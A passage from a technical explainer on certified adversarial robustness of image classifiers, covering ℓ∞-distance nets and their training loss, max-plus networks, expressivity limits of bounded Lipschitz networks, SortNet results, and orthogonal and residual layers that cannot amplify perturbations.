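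The learned factor s is necessary because an ℓ∞-distance net can't scale up its own scores. If the correct class scores 0.2 higher than nine tied classes, converting the scores to probabilities without s gives it only 12%, hardly more than the 10% of a random guess. With s = 50, its probability would be over 99.9%. The factor doesn't change which class scores highest, so the network doesn't need it after training.

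The second term is a clipped hinge loss. It is 1 for all misclassified images, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 for images that reach the target margin. Because it is constant for misclassified images, its gradient comes only from images that are classified correctly but have not reached the target margin. Zhang and colleagues argue that misclassified images have little chance of becoming robust late in training, when the gradients are sparse.

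Lowering the coefficient λ during training shifts the emphasis from cross-entropy to the clipped hinge loss. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ starts at 0.1, falls to 0.0005 as p rises, and is zero in the last 50 epochs. Cross-entropy has its greatest influence while the network still amplifies perturbations, and the clipped hinge loss dominates once the network is almost 1-Lipschitz and margins have their intended meaning.

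| Loss, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Unperturbed (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80 | 33.30 |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58 | 33.23 |
| Cross-entropy with a target margin | 53.37 | 34.91 |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | 53.51 | 39.24 |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 54.30 | 40.06 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the two terms. Clipped hinge loss alone (λ = 0) leaves the network at 10%, the level of random guessing, because an untrained network misclassifies most images and the loss provides no gradient to correct them. Decreasing λ during training adds less than a percentage point but makes the exact choice of λ less important. All 20 combinations of starting and final values that Zhang and colleagues tried gave more than 39% certified accuracy.

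The new method also used 1,300 training epochs instead of 800, but the extra training explains little of the gain. With 800 epochs, certified accuracy was still 39.61%.

The retrained network is more robust, not just easier to certify. It is provably robust on 40.06% of the test images, while the earlier network's robust accuracy was at most 37.46%. The new network's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD is 41.84%, so its robust accuracy is known to within two points. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 2.5 points lower than the earlier network's.

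The improvement was larger at larger perturbation budgets. Certified accuracy rose from 50.94% to 54.12% at 2/255 and from 19.28% to 29.04% at 16/255. On MNIST at 0.3, it rose only from 92.64% to 93.20%.

### Recent methods for units that take a maximum

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* names SortNet, which is trained with random masks, as the best-performing 1-Lipschitz architecture. Other recent progress on sparse gradients comes from research on max-plus networks, also called morphological networks. Their units output the largest of the sums xᵢ + wᵢ, or the smallest in the min-plus version. A max-plus unit that receives both x and −x can compute an ℓ∞ distance, because |xᵢ − wᵢ| is the larger of xᵢ − wᵢ and −xᵢ + wᵢ. Researchers study these networks mostly because they need few multiplications, and the following papers are about training, not robustness.

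One approach is to give the gradient more paths. *Training Deep Morphological Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2025) sums a max-plus and a min-plus unit in each layer, so that the gradient reaches two inputs instead of one, and places learned linear functions between the layers. This would weaken a robustness guarantee. If every input rises by ε, the maximum and the minimum both rise by ε and their sum by 2ε, so six such layers could enlarge a perturbation by a factor of 64 even without the linear functions. *Sparse Hybrid Linear-Morphological Networks* (2025) keeps ordinary linear layers and replaces the non-linear functions between them with max-plus layers. Many of the max-plus weights start at minus infinity, so the units ignore the corresponding inputs. These hybrids converged faster than the alternatives tested, but their linear layers still add up small changes in their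 inputs.

*Correlational Training of Morphological Neural Networks* (Fotopoulos and Maragos, 2026) replaces the usual gradient for max-plus weights. Ordinary backpropagation first determines how the unit's output should change for each image in a batch. The method then raises the weights of inputs that tend to be high on images where the output should rise, and lowers the weights of inputs that tend to be high where it should fall. A weight can be updated even if its input wasn't the largest.

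For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, A and B, with weights of zero, and a batch contains four images. A has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, while B is always 1. The output is always 1, but it should rise by some amount for the first two images and fall by the same amount for the last two. The true gradient for A's weight is zero because A is never the largest, and the gradient for B's weight is zero because the four contributions cancel. Ordinary training therefore changes neither weight, even though A contains the information the unit needs. Because A correlates with the desired change, the new rule raises A's weight relative to B's until A determines the output.

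On MNIST, this raised the average accuracy of a max-plus and min-plus network from 62.46% to 95.30%, compared with 98.19% for an ordinary ReLU network. Part of the gain may come from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for the new method. On CIFAR-10, both methods used the same rate, and accuracy rose from 63.96% to 70.20% in a transformer with max-plus and min-plus units in some of its layers. The standard transformer reached 81.08%.

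The image experiments used a smoothed maximum,

τ · log(e^((x₁ + w₁)/τ) + … + e^((xₙ + wₙ)/τ)),

which approaches the true maximum as τ approaches zero. Fotopoulos and Maragos found that image classifiers worked better with τ = 1 than with the true maximum, and they consider training with the true maximum an open problem. For robustness, this smoothing has an advantage over the ℓp relaxation. Its derivatives with respect to the inputs are all positive and add up to 1, so changing every input by ε changes the output by at most ε for any value of τ. A network of such units would stay 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm throughout training, and a hinge loss would keep its meaning. The networks in these experiments don't have this guarantee, because they also multiply their inputs by learned factors that can enlarge a perturbation.

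Enaieh and Fercoq (2026), in *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks*, use sparse gradients to save computation. In a max-plus model with random starting weights, they found that 4.8% of the gradient's entries were non-zero on average for a single MNIST image, compared with 82% when they averaged the loss over all images. They therefore update the network using only the training image with the highest loss. Each step then changes at most one parameter per class in each layer, and a tree of pairwise comparisons tracks which image has the highest loss without searching the whole dataset. If the highest loss falls below log 2, the network gives every training image's correct class a probability above one half, so it classifies all of them correctly. However, a single mislabelled image could dominate the training.

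Basing the units' starting values on training data can also avoid the problems of poor random initialization. Each hidden unit starts as the negative ℓ∞ distance to a randomly chosen training image, multiplied by a constant, and the output layer favours that image's class. Training thus starts from a classifier that compares each input with a few stored examples, much as traditional RBF networks start with centres among the training data.

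## Which functions bounded units can represent

A 1-Lipschitz network can't match a function such as x² where the function's slope exceeds 1. This limit has little effect on a classifier, because multiplying all its scores by 10 raises both the margins and the Lipschitz constant tenfold and leaves every certified radius unchanged. A more important limit is that some networks of bounded units can't approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In the ℓ∞ norm, networks of linear units with bounded weights can't approximate even the maximum of two numbers, whereas networks of ℓ∞ distance units, or of units that sort, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

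### Bounded weights and the logical OR

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. The activation, the one-input function that follows the weighted sum, preserves this guarantee if it never changes faster than its input. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) call a network of such layers a standard Lipschitz network, and proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that it can certify very little robustness on some simple datasets.

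Suppose each of d inputs is 0 or 1, and the correct label is their logical OR. The dataset contains the all-zero input and the d inputs with a single 1. Any two of these points are ℓ∞ distance 1 apart, so a nearest-neighbor classifier has a certified radius of 1/2 on all of them. To respond to every input, a linear unit must split a total weight of 1 among them, so at least one weight is at most 1/d. Switching on that input changes the output by at most 1/d. Taking the maximum of the inputs involves no such split, so the output rises from 0 to 1 whichever input switches on.

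Extra layers don't raise the limit on a network's total response to its inputs. A unit's total response is the sum of the sizes of the d changes in its output when each input switches on alone. In the first layer, this total is at most the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1. A unit in the next layer combines units whose totals are at most 1, using weights whose absolute values also add up to at most 1, so its own total is at most 1. Activations can only shrink the changes. Each final score therefore has a total response of at most 1 across the d inputs, however deep or wide the network is.

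The limit on the certified radius follows from this. The totals for the two class scores add up to at most 2, so there is some input whose switching on changes the two scores by at most 2/d together. That change has to cancel the margin of one class and build up the margin of the other. The two margins therefore add up to at most 2/d, the smaller is at most 1/d, and its certified radius is at most

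1/(2d).

Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for every non-constant symmetric Boolean function. A symmetric function's value depends only on how many inputs are 1. Examples are AND, the majority vote and XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. For each of these functions there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies more than 1/(2d). The limit can't be lowered, because a one-layer network that averages its inputs and applies a suitable zigzag activation reaches it.

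The limit is 1/4 with two inputs and 0.0006, or about a sixth of one brightness level, with 784. The two-layer distance network worked out by hand earlier solves the two-input XOR problem, deciding whether two numbers are the same or different, and certifies 1/2 at all four corners.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why standard Lipschitz networks do badly on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The link is plausible but indirect, because the proof relies on inputs that have different labels but differ in only one coordinate. Handwritten digits of different classes differ in many pixels, and a weighted sum can pool those differences, so the theorem sets no limit for MNIST itself.

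The limit also depends on bounding each layer separately. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the larger of two non-negative numbers as x + ReLU(y − x). The absolute values of the weights in y − x add up to 2, as do those in the final sum, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 4. The true Lipschitz constant of the maximum is 1. A method that bounds the whole network at once might certify much more, though Zhang and colleagues expect it to need more computation.

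### Why a better activation is not enough

Researchers first attributed the limits on what bounded networks can represent to the activation function. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, and bounded layers can't restore the lost slope. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved a version of this for the ℓ2 norm in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. If a bounded network with activations that never decrease has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, it must compute a linear function. Such a network therefore can't represent |x| exactly, even though |x| is 1-Lipschitz.

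Using the absolute value itself as the activation avoids this problem, because its slope always has size 1. But the limit of 1/(2d) holds for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including this one. The following formula for the larger of two numbers shows what goes wrong:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

Each term on the right is the output of a permitted unit, with weights of size 1/2. Adding the two terms takes two weights of 1, which exceeds the permitted total. Halving both weights satisfies the constraint but gives only half the maximum.

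Zhang and colleagues also calculated the size of the unavoidable error. For inputs between 0 and 1, every standard Lipschitz network misses the largest of d inputs by at least

1/2 − 1/(2d)

at some point. This is 0.25 for two inputs and 0.495 for a hundred. A network that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so with many inputs the best standard Lipschitz network is hardly better.

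### Order statistics and sorting

The same error bound applies to the other order statistics of the inputs, from the second largest down to the smallest. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the k-th largest input is 1 exactly when at least k of them are 1. The maximum is therefore OR, the minimum is AND, and the middle value is a majority vote.

Order statistics are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the k-th largest input is t, so k inputs are at least t. If each input changes by at most ε, those k inputs are still at least t − ε, so the k-th largest can't fall by more than ε. By a similar argument, it can't rise by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues conclude that order statistics are what standard Lipschitz networks lack.

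Anil and colleagues introduced GroupSort networks, which have bounded linear layers. In place of an activation, the network divides each layer's outputs into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it neither enlarges a perturbation nor reduces a slope. In the version with groups of two, called MaxMin, the outputs 3, 1, 2, 5 become 3, 1, 5, 2.

To show that these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, Anil and colleagues adapted a classical theorem by Stone and Weierstrass. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all others on a closed, bounded region if it has two properties:

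- For any two functions in the family, their pointwise maximum and minimum are also in the family.
- For any two points, some function in the family takes any chosen pair of values there, provided the values differ by no more than the distance between the points.

Running two networks side by side and sorting their two outputs provides the first property. This is always allowed in the ℓ∞ norm because each unit has its own limit on its weights, which doesn't change when units are placed side by side. A single bounded linear layer provides the second property.

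The theorem says nothing about depth, and MaxMin needs a lot of it. Each pair compares only two values, so finding the largest of d inputs works like a knockout tournament. For 784 inputs, this takes ten rounds and a final linear layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that no shallower MaxMin network can do it, however wide it is. In the earlier argument, each unit's changes added up to at most 1. A maximum of two linear units can double that total, so M linear layers with MaxMin between them reach at most 2^(M−1). The resulting error in an order statistic is at least

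1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

at some point. Earlier experiments used at most four layers, for which the error with 784 inputs is at least 0.495. The result settled a question about depth left open by *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), which analyses MaxMin networks through the piecewise linear functions they can represent.

Some Boolean functions of d inputs need a network whose depth is proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues show that on inputs of 0 and 1, weighted sums add no power to a MaxMin network, so it can represent only what a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates with negation can. Claude Shannon proved that most Boolean functions of d inputs need on the order of 2^d/d gates. A circuit with one output and M layers has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, so for most functions M must grow in proportion to d.

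Sorting larger groups would reduce the necessary depth, but it takes more computation and makes training harder. In practice, MaxMin has performed poorly in the ℓ∞ norm. The GroupSort network, which used MaxMin, had a certified accuracy on MNIST of 79.0% at a budget of 0.1 but only 2.0% at 0.3. An attack at the larger budget reduced its accuracy to 34.0%, so the network was fragile as well as hard to certify. Zhang and colleagues now attribute this to its shallow depth, but no experiment separates this explanation from the earlier ones, which were its training procedure and its small size.

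### The ℓ2 norm is more forgiving

The formula for max(x, y) that fails in ℓ∞ works in ℓ2. A linear layer can output (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 without changing the ℓ2 length of its input. After taking the absolute value of the second output, the network can compute max(x, y) exactly with a unit that weights both values by 1/√2 and adds them. This unit's weight vector has an ℓ2 length of 1, so it satisfies the ℓ2 constraint.

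ReLU can also produce the maximum if a layer adds its result to its own input, as layers in residual networks do. One such layer turns (x, y) into

(x + ReLU(y − x), y − ReLU(y − x)),

which is the larger number followed by the smaller. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, used this to prove that bounded residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

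*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) proved that even plain ReLU networks can do this in ℓ2, for any number of outputs. They still can't represent |x| exactly, but they can approximate it as closely as desired. The construction moves the data from the inputs to the desired outputs in J small steps, using many ReLU layers to approximate each step. Each step shrinks the data slightly, and the total shrinkage factor is cos(π/2J)^J. The data shrinks by about 12% over ten steps but only 1.2% over a hundred, so the loss becomes negligible with enough steps.

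The proof also resolves a question that Anil and colleagues left open, whether MaxMin networks with ℓ2-bounded layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Fixing one member of each pair at zero makes the larger value max(x, 0), which is ReLU, so these MaxMin networks can represent every function that the ReLU networks can.

Goujon notes that the construction may need arbitrary depth and doesn't address how well such networks train. Experiments by Anil and colleagues suggest a wide gap between what these networks can represent and what they learn in training. They trained ℓ2-bounded networks to approximate cones with a slope of 1, using an objective whose best possible value is 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU reached 0.46, MaxMin 0.72 and a full sort of each layer 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU rose to 0.49 and MaxMin to 0.88.

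### Distance units as logic gates

An ℓ∞ distance unit contains a maximum, so it can act as an OR gate with any number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues give the parameters. The bias is −1, and the learned point has one of three values in each coordinate:

- −1 if the input should count as it is, so that the difference is 1 for an input of 0 and 2 for an input of 1.
- 2 if the input should count in negated form, so that the difference is 2 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1.
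- 1/2 if the unit should ignore the input, so that the difference is always 1/2.

The largest difference is 2 if any of the chosen conditions holds, and otherwise 1. Subtracting 1 gives the OR of those conditions.

Two layers of these gates can represent any Boolean function. The first layer has one hidden unit for each input pattern where the function should be 1. That unit outputs 0 for its pattern and 1 for all others. The output unit gives 1 if any hidden unit outputs 0, and 0 otherwise. For example, XOR with two inputs should be 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it uses two hidden units, with learned points (−1, 2) and (2, −1). The output unit has the learned point (2, 2). For the input (0, 1), the hidden outputs are 0 and 1, so the output is max(2, 1) − 1 = 1. For (0, 0), both hidden outputs are 1, so the output is max(1, 1) − 1 = 0.

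Two layers can also compute every order statistic, even when the inputs aren't restricted to 0 and 1. The k-th largest input is the largest of the minimums of all groups of k inputs, so each hidden unit computes the minimum of one group and the output unit takes the maximum.

This two-layer construction needs about 185,000 hidden units to compute the middle value of 20 inputs, and that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A deeper network of distance units can sort its inputs step by step and needs far fewer. The advantage over MaxMin is therefore that two layers are enough in principle, though they are not always practical.

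### A maximum of pyramids

Distance units can also approximate continuous functions. In their first paper on ℓ∞-distance nets, Zhang and colleagues proved that these nets can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm on a bounded region, to within any chosen positive error throughout the region. No layer needs more than d + 2 units, where d is the number of inputs.

The usual proof for ordinary networks adds up many small bumps, but a sum of bumps can be steeper than any of them. Zhang and colleagues take a maximum instead. They place a grid of points z over the region, with a spacing of ε/2, and give each one the function

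f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞.

Its graph is a pyramid with its peak at height f(z) and sides that fall with a slope of 1. Since f never falls faster than that, no pyramid rises above f. Every x has a grid point z within ε/2, so f(z) is at most ε/2 below f(x), and the pyramid at z drops by at most another ε/2 between z and x. The highest pyramid at x is therefore at most ε below f(x).

Zhang and colleagues build this with narrow layers, using d units in each layer to pass the inputs on unchanged. Another unit computes the pyramids one after another, and the last unit keeps the highest value so far. These steps are possible because a single distance unit can copy a value, negate it or take the larger of two values. A large offset in the learned point makes the chosen coordinates dominate the distance, and the bias then removes the offset.

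A two-layer network can also represent the pyramids if its width is unlimited. The hidden units compute the distances to all the grid points, and an output unit with large offsets picks the highest pyramid. According to *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), nobody had yet proved that any type of fixed-depth network could approximate all Lipschitz functions in this way.

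Neither version is a practical method. For two inputs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the grid has 441 points. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and an error as large as 0.5, it has 5⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with 548 digits.

### Storing the training set

A classifier only needs large margins at the images it has to classify, which takes a much smaller network than matching a given function everywhere. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues consider n training images in which any two from different classes are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞ distance. They prove that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with n hidden units can certify all n images at a perturbation budget of r.

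Each hidden unit has one training image as its learned point and no bias, so the hidden units output the distances D₁ to Dₙ from the input to each training image. Let R be the largest ℓ∞ norm of any training image, and let C = 4R. The output unit for each class has a bias of −C and a learned point with C in the positions of that class's images and 0 elsewhere.

The choice of C makes the output unit look only at its own class. Two training images are at most 2R apart, which is C/2. For an input from the training set, the coordinate differences at the unit's own class are C − Dᵢ, which is at least C/2. At all other positions they are simply Dᵢ, which is at most C/2. The largest difference is therefore C minus the smallest distance to an image of the class. Adding the bias leaves

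score = −(distance to the nearest training image of this class).

A training image is at distance 0 from itself, so its own class scores 0. Every other class scores below −2r, because its images are more than 2r away. The margin therefore exceeds 2r, and since the network is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius exceeds r. With pixel values from 0 to 1, distances never exceed 1, so C = 2, the value used in the earlier example with four corners, is large enough.

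No classifier can resist all perturbations of size up to r if two images with different labels are at most 2r apart. The point halfway between the images lies within r of both, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them.

Zhang and colleagues quote r as 0.369 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10, or 94 and 27 brightness levels. Both are well above the usual perturbation budgets of 0.3 and 8/255. The required network is also a realistic size. For CIFAR-10, it needs 50,000 hidden units with 3,072 coordinates each, or about 154 million numbers, compared with 121 million in the network that Zhang and colleagues trained. They contrast their result with a 2021 theorem by Mirman, Baader and Vechev, which describes a dataset of only three well-separated points. For every ordinary network, interval bound propagation fails to certify at least one of these points at radius r.

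However, the constructed network only memorizes the training images. It gives a new image the label of the nearest stored one, and the theorem doesn't establish how often that label is right or how large the margin will be. There is little reason to expect good results on photographs, because the ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the colour value that differs most. A bright reflection can put two pictures of the same car as far apart as a picture of a car and a picture of a frog. The construction shows that limited sensitivity doesn't prevent a network from fitting the training data robustly, but it doesn't show whether a 1-Lipschitz network can be both accurate and robust on new images.

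### SortNet

An ℓ∞ distance unit uses only the largest difference and discards the rest. GroupSort uses other order statistics too, but in practice only within pairs. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues combined the two designs in SortNet, whose units output

w · sort(σ(x + b)), where |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ≤ 1.

Each unit adds its own bias vector b to the inputs, applies a 1-Lipschitz activation σ to each result, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum. The weights are assigned by rank, so w₁ multiplies the largest value, whichever input produced it. None of the four steps can enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation.

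An ℓ∞ distance unit is the special case in which b is the negative of the learned point, σ is the absolute value, and the weights are 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others. A constant added to the unit's output makes no difference, because the next layer's biases can absorb it.

SortNet reproduces GroupSort by using biases to keep the groups' values apart. Suppose a layer should sort the values 3, 1, 2, 5 in pairs. Subtracting 100 from the last two gives 3, 1, −98, −95, and sorting the whole list gives 3, 1, −95, −98. The next layer's biases can then add 100 back to the last two, which gives 3, 1, 5, 2, the same result as MaxMin.

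Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow, so Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights as a geometric series,

wₖ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1),

with ρ between 0 and 1. This choice allows them to estimate the weighted sum without sorting. They keep each value with probability 1 − ρ, replace it with zero otherwise, and take the maximum. The k-th largest value is the result if it survives and the k − 1 larger ones don't, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). This is exactly wₖ, so the average over all random choices equals the weighted sum. The values must not be negative, because a discarded value counts as zero and would otherwise beat them. Using the absolute value as the activation ensures this.

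For example, if the values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21 and 0.063, and the weighted sum is 0.35 + 0.063 + 0.0063 ≈ 0.419. The random version outputs 0.5 in 70% of cases, 0.3 in 21%, 0.1 in 6.3% and 0 in the remaining 2.7%, so its average output is the same. With ρ = 0, nothing drops out and the unit is an ordinary ℓ∞ distance unit.

The random choices also spread the gradient, because the second largest value receives it whenever the largest is dropped. Zhang and colleagues still needed the ℓp relaxation, which suggests that random dropping doesn't fully solve the problem of sparse gradients. The estimate is exact on average only for a single unit with fixed inputs. In a network of several layers, later units take the maximum of random values, and the average of a maximum generally differs from the maximum of the averages.

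After training, the network uses no randomness. Each unit computes the weighted sum of its ten largest values and ignores the others, whose total weight is ρ¹⁰, or about 0.000006 for ρ = 0.3. The remaining weights add up to less than 1, so the network is still 1-Lipschitz with these shorter sums, and the certificate is no weaker.

### SortNet's results

The CIFAR-10 networks had the same size and layout as the earlier ℓ∞-distance nets. The table compares their results, in percent, with those of the ℓ∞-distance net trained with the improved loss.

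| Network | Unperturbed, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unperturbed, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net | 60.61 | 54.12 | 54.30 | 40.06 |
| SortNet | 65.96 | 56.67 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| SortNet with an ordinary network on top | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.13 | 39.99 |

SortNet's certified accuracies are the best of eight training runs. At 2/255 this hardly affects the comparison, since even the worst run of the plain SortNet reached 55.97%, clearly more than the ℓ∞-distance net. At 8/255, the eight runs ranged from 39.29% to 40.39%, with a median of 40.08%, almost the same as the ℓ∞-distance net's 40.06%. The additional order statistics therefore improved certified accuracy at 2/255 but not clearly at 8/255.

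SortNet's advantage was larger when Zhang and colleagues trained networks that differed only in ρ. Certified accuracy was often more than five points higher at ρ = 0.3 than at ρ = 0. The ℓ∞-distance net in the table was trained with a procedure designed for it, including special starting values, and SortNet was trained without these. SortNet's advantage at 8/255 may therefore come from being easier to train rather than from being able to represent better classifiers.

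COLT, a method for ordinary networks, did better than SortNet at a perturbation size of 2/255, with 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% accuracy on unperturbed images. Certifying the test set took about 100,000 seconds with COLT, compared with 8 seconds with SortNet.

SortNet also worked on a much larger problem, a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 1/255, a SortNet with an ordinary network on top certified 9.54% of the test images, compared with 8.73% for the best earlier method, CROWN-IBP. The improvement was small but consistent, as all eight runs certified at least 9.35%. The same network classified only 14.79% of unperturbed images correctly, slightly fewer than CROWN-IBP's 16.23%. It certified nearly two thirds of the images it classified correctly.

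## Linear layers constrained not to amplify perturbations

The main alternative to distance units keeps the weighted sum and limits how much a whole layer can enlarge a perturbation. Researchers usually set this limit in the ℓ2 norm, where bounded linear layers avoid the difficulty computing maximums that they have in ℓ∞. The certified radius of the resulting 1-Lipschitz network is the margin divided by √2.

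### Why limiting the largest stretch is not enough

A linear layer outputs Wx + b, so changing x by δ changes the output by Wδ. W stretches or shrinks δ by a factor that depends on δ's direction. The singular values of W are its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest one, the spectral norm, is the layer's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2.

Spectral normalization divides W by its spectral norm, so that the resulting matrix lengthens no vector. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) describes how programs usually estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by W's transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so certificates that rely on it can overstate robustness. Brau and colleagues therefore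 recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by one number, so it shrinks every direction by the same factor, including those the matrix already shrank. If W has singular values of 2 and 0.5, they become 1 and 0.25. Five such layers with aligned directions reduce a difference in the second direction to about a thousandth of its size. The guarantee still holds, but any margin that depends on this direction almost disappears. Training suffers too, because the error gradient passes back through the same matrices. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies bounded layers to object detection, therefore keeps all singular values close to 1.

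An orthogonal matrix has singular values of exactly 1. It satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

‖Wδ‖₂² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂².

The layer preserves the length of every perturbation, and also the length of every useful difference between two images.

The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) rotates the plane by about 37 degrees. It turns the perturbation (0.1, 0) into (0.08, 0.06), which still has an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. It turns (0.1, −0.1) into (0.14, −0.02), which keeps the ℓ2 norm at 0.141 but raises the ℓ∞ norm from 0.1 to 0.14. An orthogonal layer therefore isn't necessarily 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞.

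### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

An ordinary gradient step adjusts each weight separately, which soon destroys orthogonality. Researchers have dealt with this by changing the loss, the network or the optimizer.

**A penalty in the loss.** Parseval networks, which Brau and colleagues trace to 2017, add the term

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the training loss, where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries. With β and the step size both set to ½, one gradient step on this penalty alone changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In real training, the classification loss pulls the weights elsewhere at the same time, so W ends up only near an orthogonal matrix, and some singular values may exceed 1. The penalty thus gives no certificate until someone measures the spectral norms.

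The same update is also the basic step of Björck orthogonalization, a method from 1971 that Anil and colleagues applied directly to the weights. They found that a few iterations per training step were enough for classification if they used more iterations towards the end of training. Stopping early is safe if all singular values start at or below 1, because the update never raises them above 1.

The network can instead learn an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it using a formula that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for any θ. The table lists four such formulas, where A = θ − θᵀ.

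| Method | W | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | all 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) | all 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | θD^(−1/2) | at most 1 |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | all 1 |

In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and the numbers −a and a off it. The exponential gives a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley transform gives a rotation by 2·arctan(a). For a = 1/3, these angles are 19 and 37 degrees, and the Cayley transform produces exactly the rotation matrix from the example above. Gradient descent can change a freely because every value gives a rotation.

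Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced AOL, which only rescales the columns of θ. Each entry Dᵢ of the diagonal matrix D is the sum of the absolute values of column i's dot products with all columns, including itself. Since 2|yᵢyⱼ| is at most yᵢ² + yⱼ², the squared length of θy is at most the sum of Dᵢyᵢ². Dividing each column by √Dᵢ therefore keeps the layer from lengthening any vector. This scaling gives a column a length of 1 if it is perpendicular to all the others, and a shorter length otherwise. Wide margins require layers that shrink their inputs as little as possible, which probably explains why their trained matrices ended up close to orthogonal.

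The block reflector comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its weight matrix is W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows. The product θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by θ's columns. Subtracting that part twice reverses it and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, if θ is the single column (1, −1), W swaps the two coordinates. If θ were square, its columns would span the whole space, so W would always be −I and the layer would have nothing to learn.

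A block reflector can't represent every orthogonal matrix. In the plane it produces only mirror reflections, though two in a row make a rotation. Its advantage over two earlier methods is that it needs no iterative approximation. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) truncates the series for the exponential, which can leave a layer that isn't quite 1-Lipschitz. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) computes a matrix square root by Newton's method, which Lai and colleagues found sometimes failed even at 64-bit precision, for instance with a standard random initialization.

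**A different optimizer.** The third approach starts with an orthogonal W and takes only steps that keep it orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the step size, the update is

W ← W · exp(−η · (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2).

The matrix in the exponent has the same form as A, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Suppose W is the 37-degree rotation and the loss would fall if its top left entry, 0.8, were larger. An ordinary gradient step might raise that entry to 0.9 and leave the other three unchanged, and the layer would then lengthen the vector (1, 0) by 8%. With the same gradient and step size, the update above instead turns the rotation back by 0.03 radians. The top left entry rises to 0.818, and the 0.6 below it falls to 0.576.

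Evaluating a matrix exponential at every step takes a lot of computation. Large networks need small step sizes anyway, so *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps only the first three terms of the series when the exponent's size is below 0.05. The first omitted term is then at most about 0.00002 in size. These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data, *LipNeXt* replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Leaving out this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point.

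### Residual layers that cannot amplify

Deep networks are easier to train if each layer adds its result to its own input. This can double a perturbation, because x + g(x) may change by twice as much as x even if g is 1-Lipschitz. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) avoids the problem with the convex potential layer (CPL),

f(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b),

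where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. When x changes by δ, each ReLU passes on between none and all of the change in its input. The subtracted term therefore changes by (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀSθδ, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The symmetric matrix θᵀSθ stretches its own perpendicular directions by factors between 0 and ‖θ‖². Subtracting the scaled version from the identity leaves factors between −1 and 1, so the layer can't lengthen δ.

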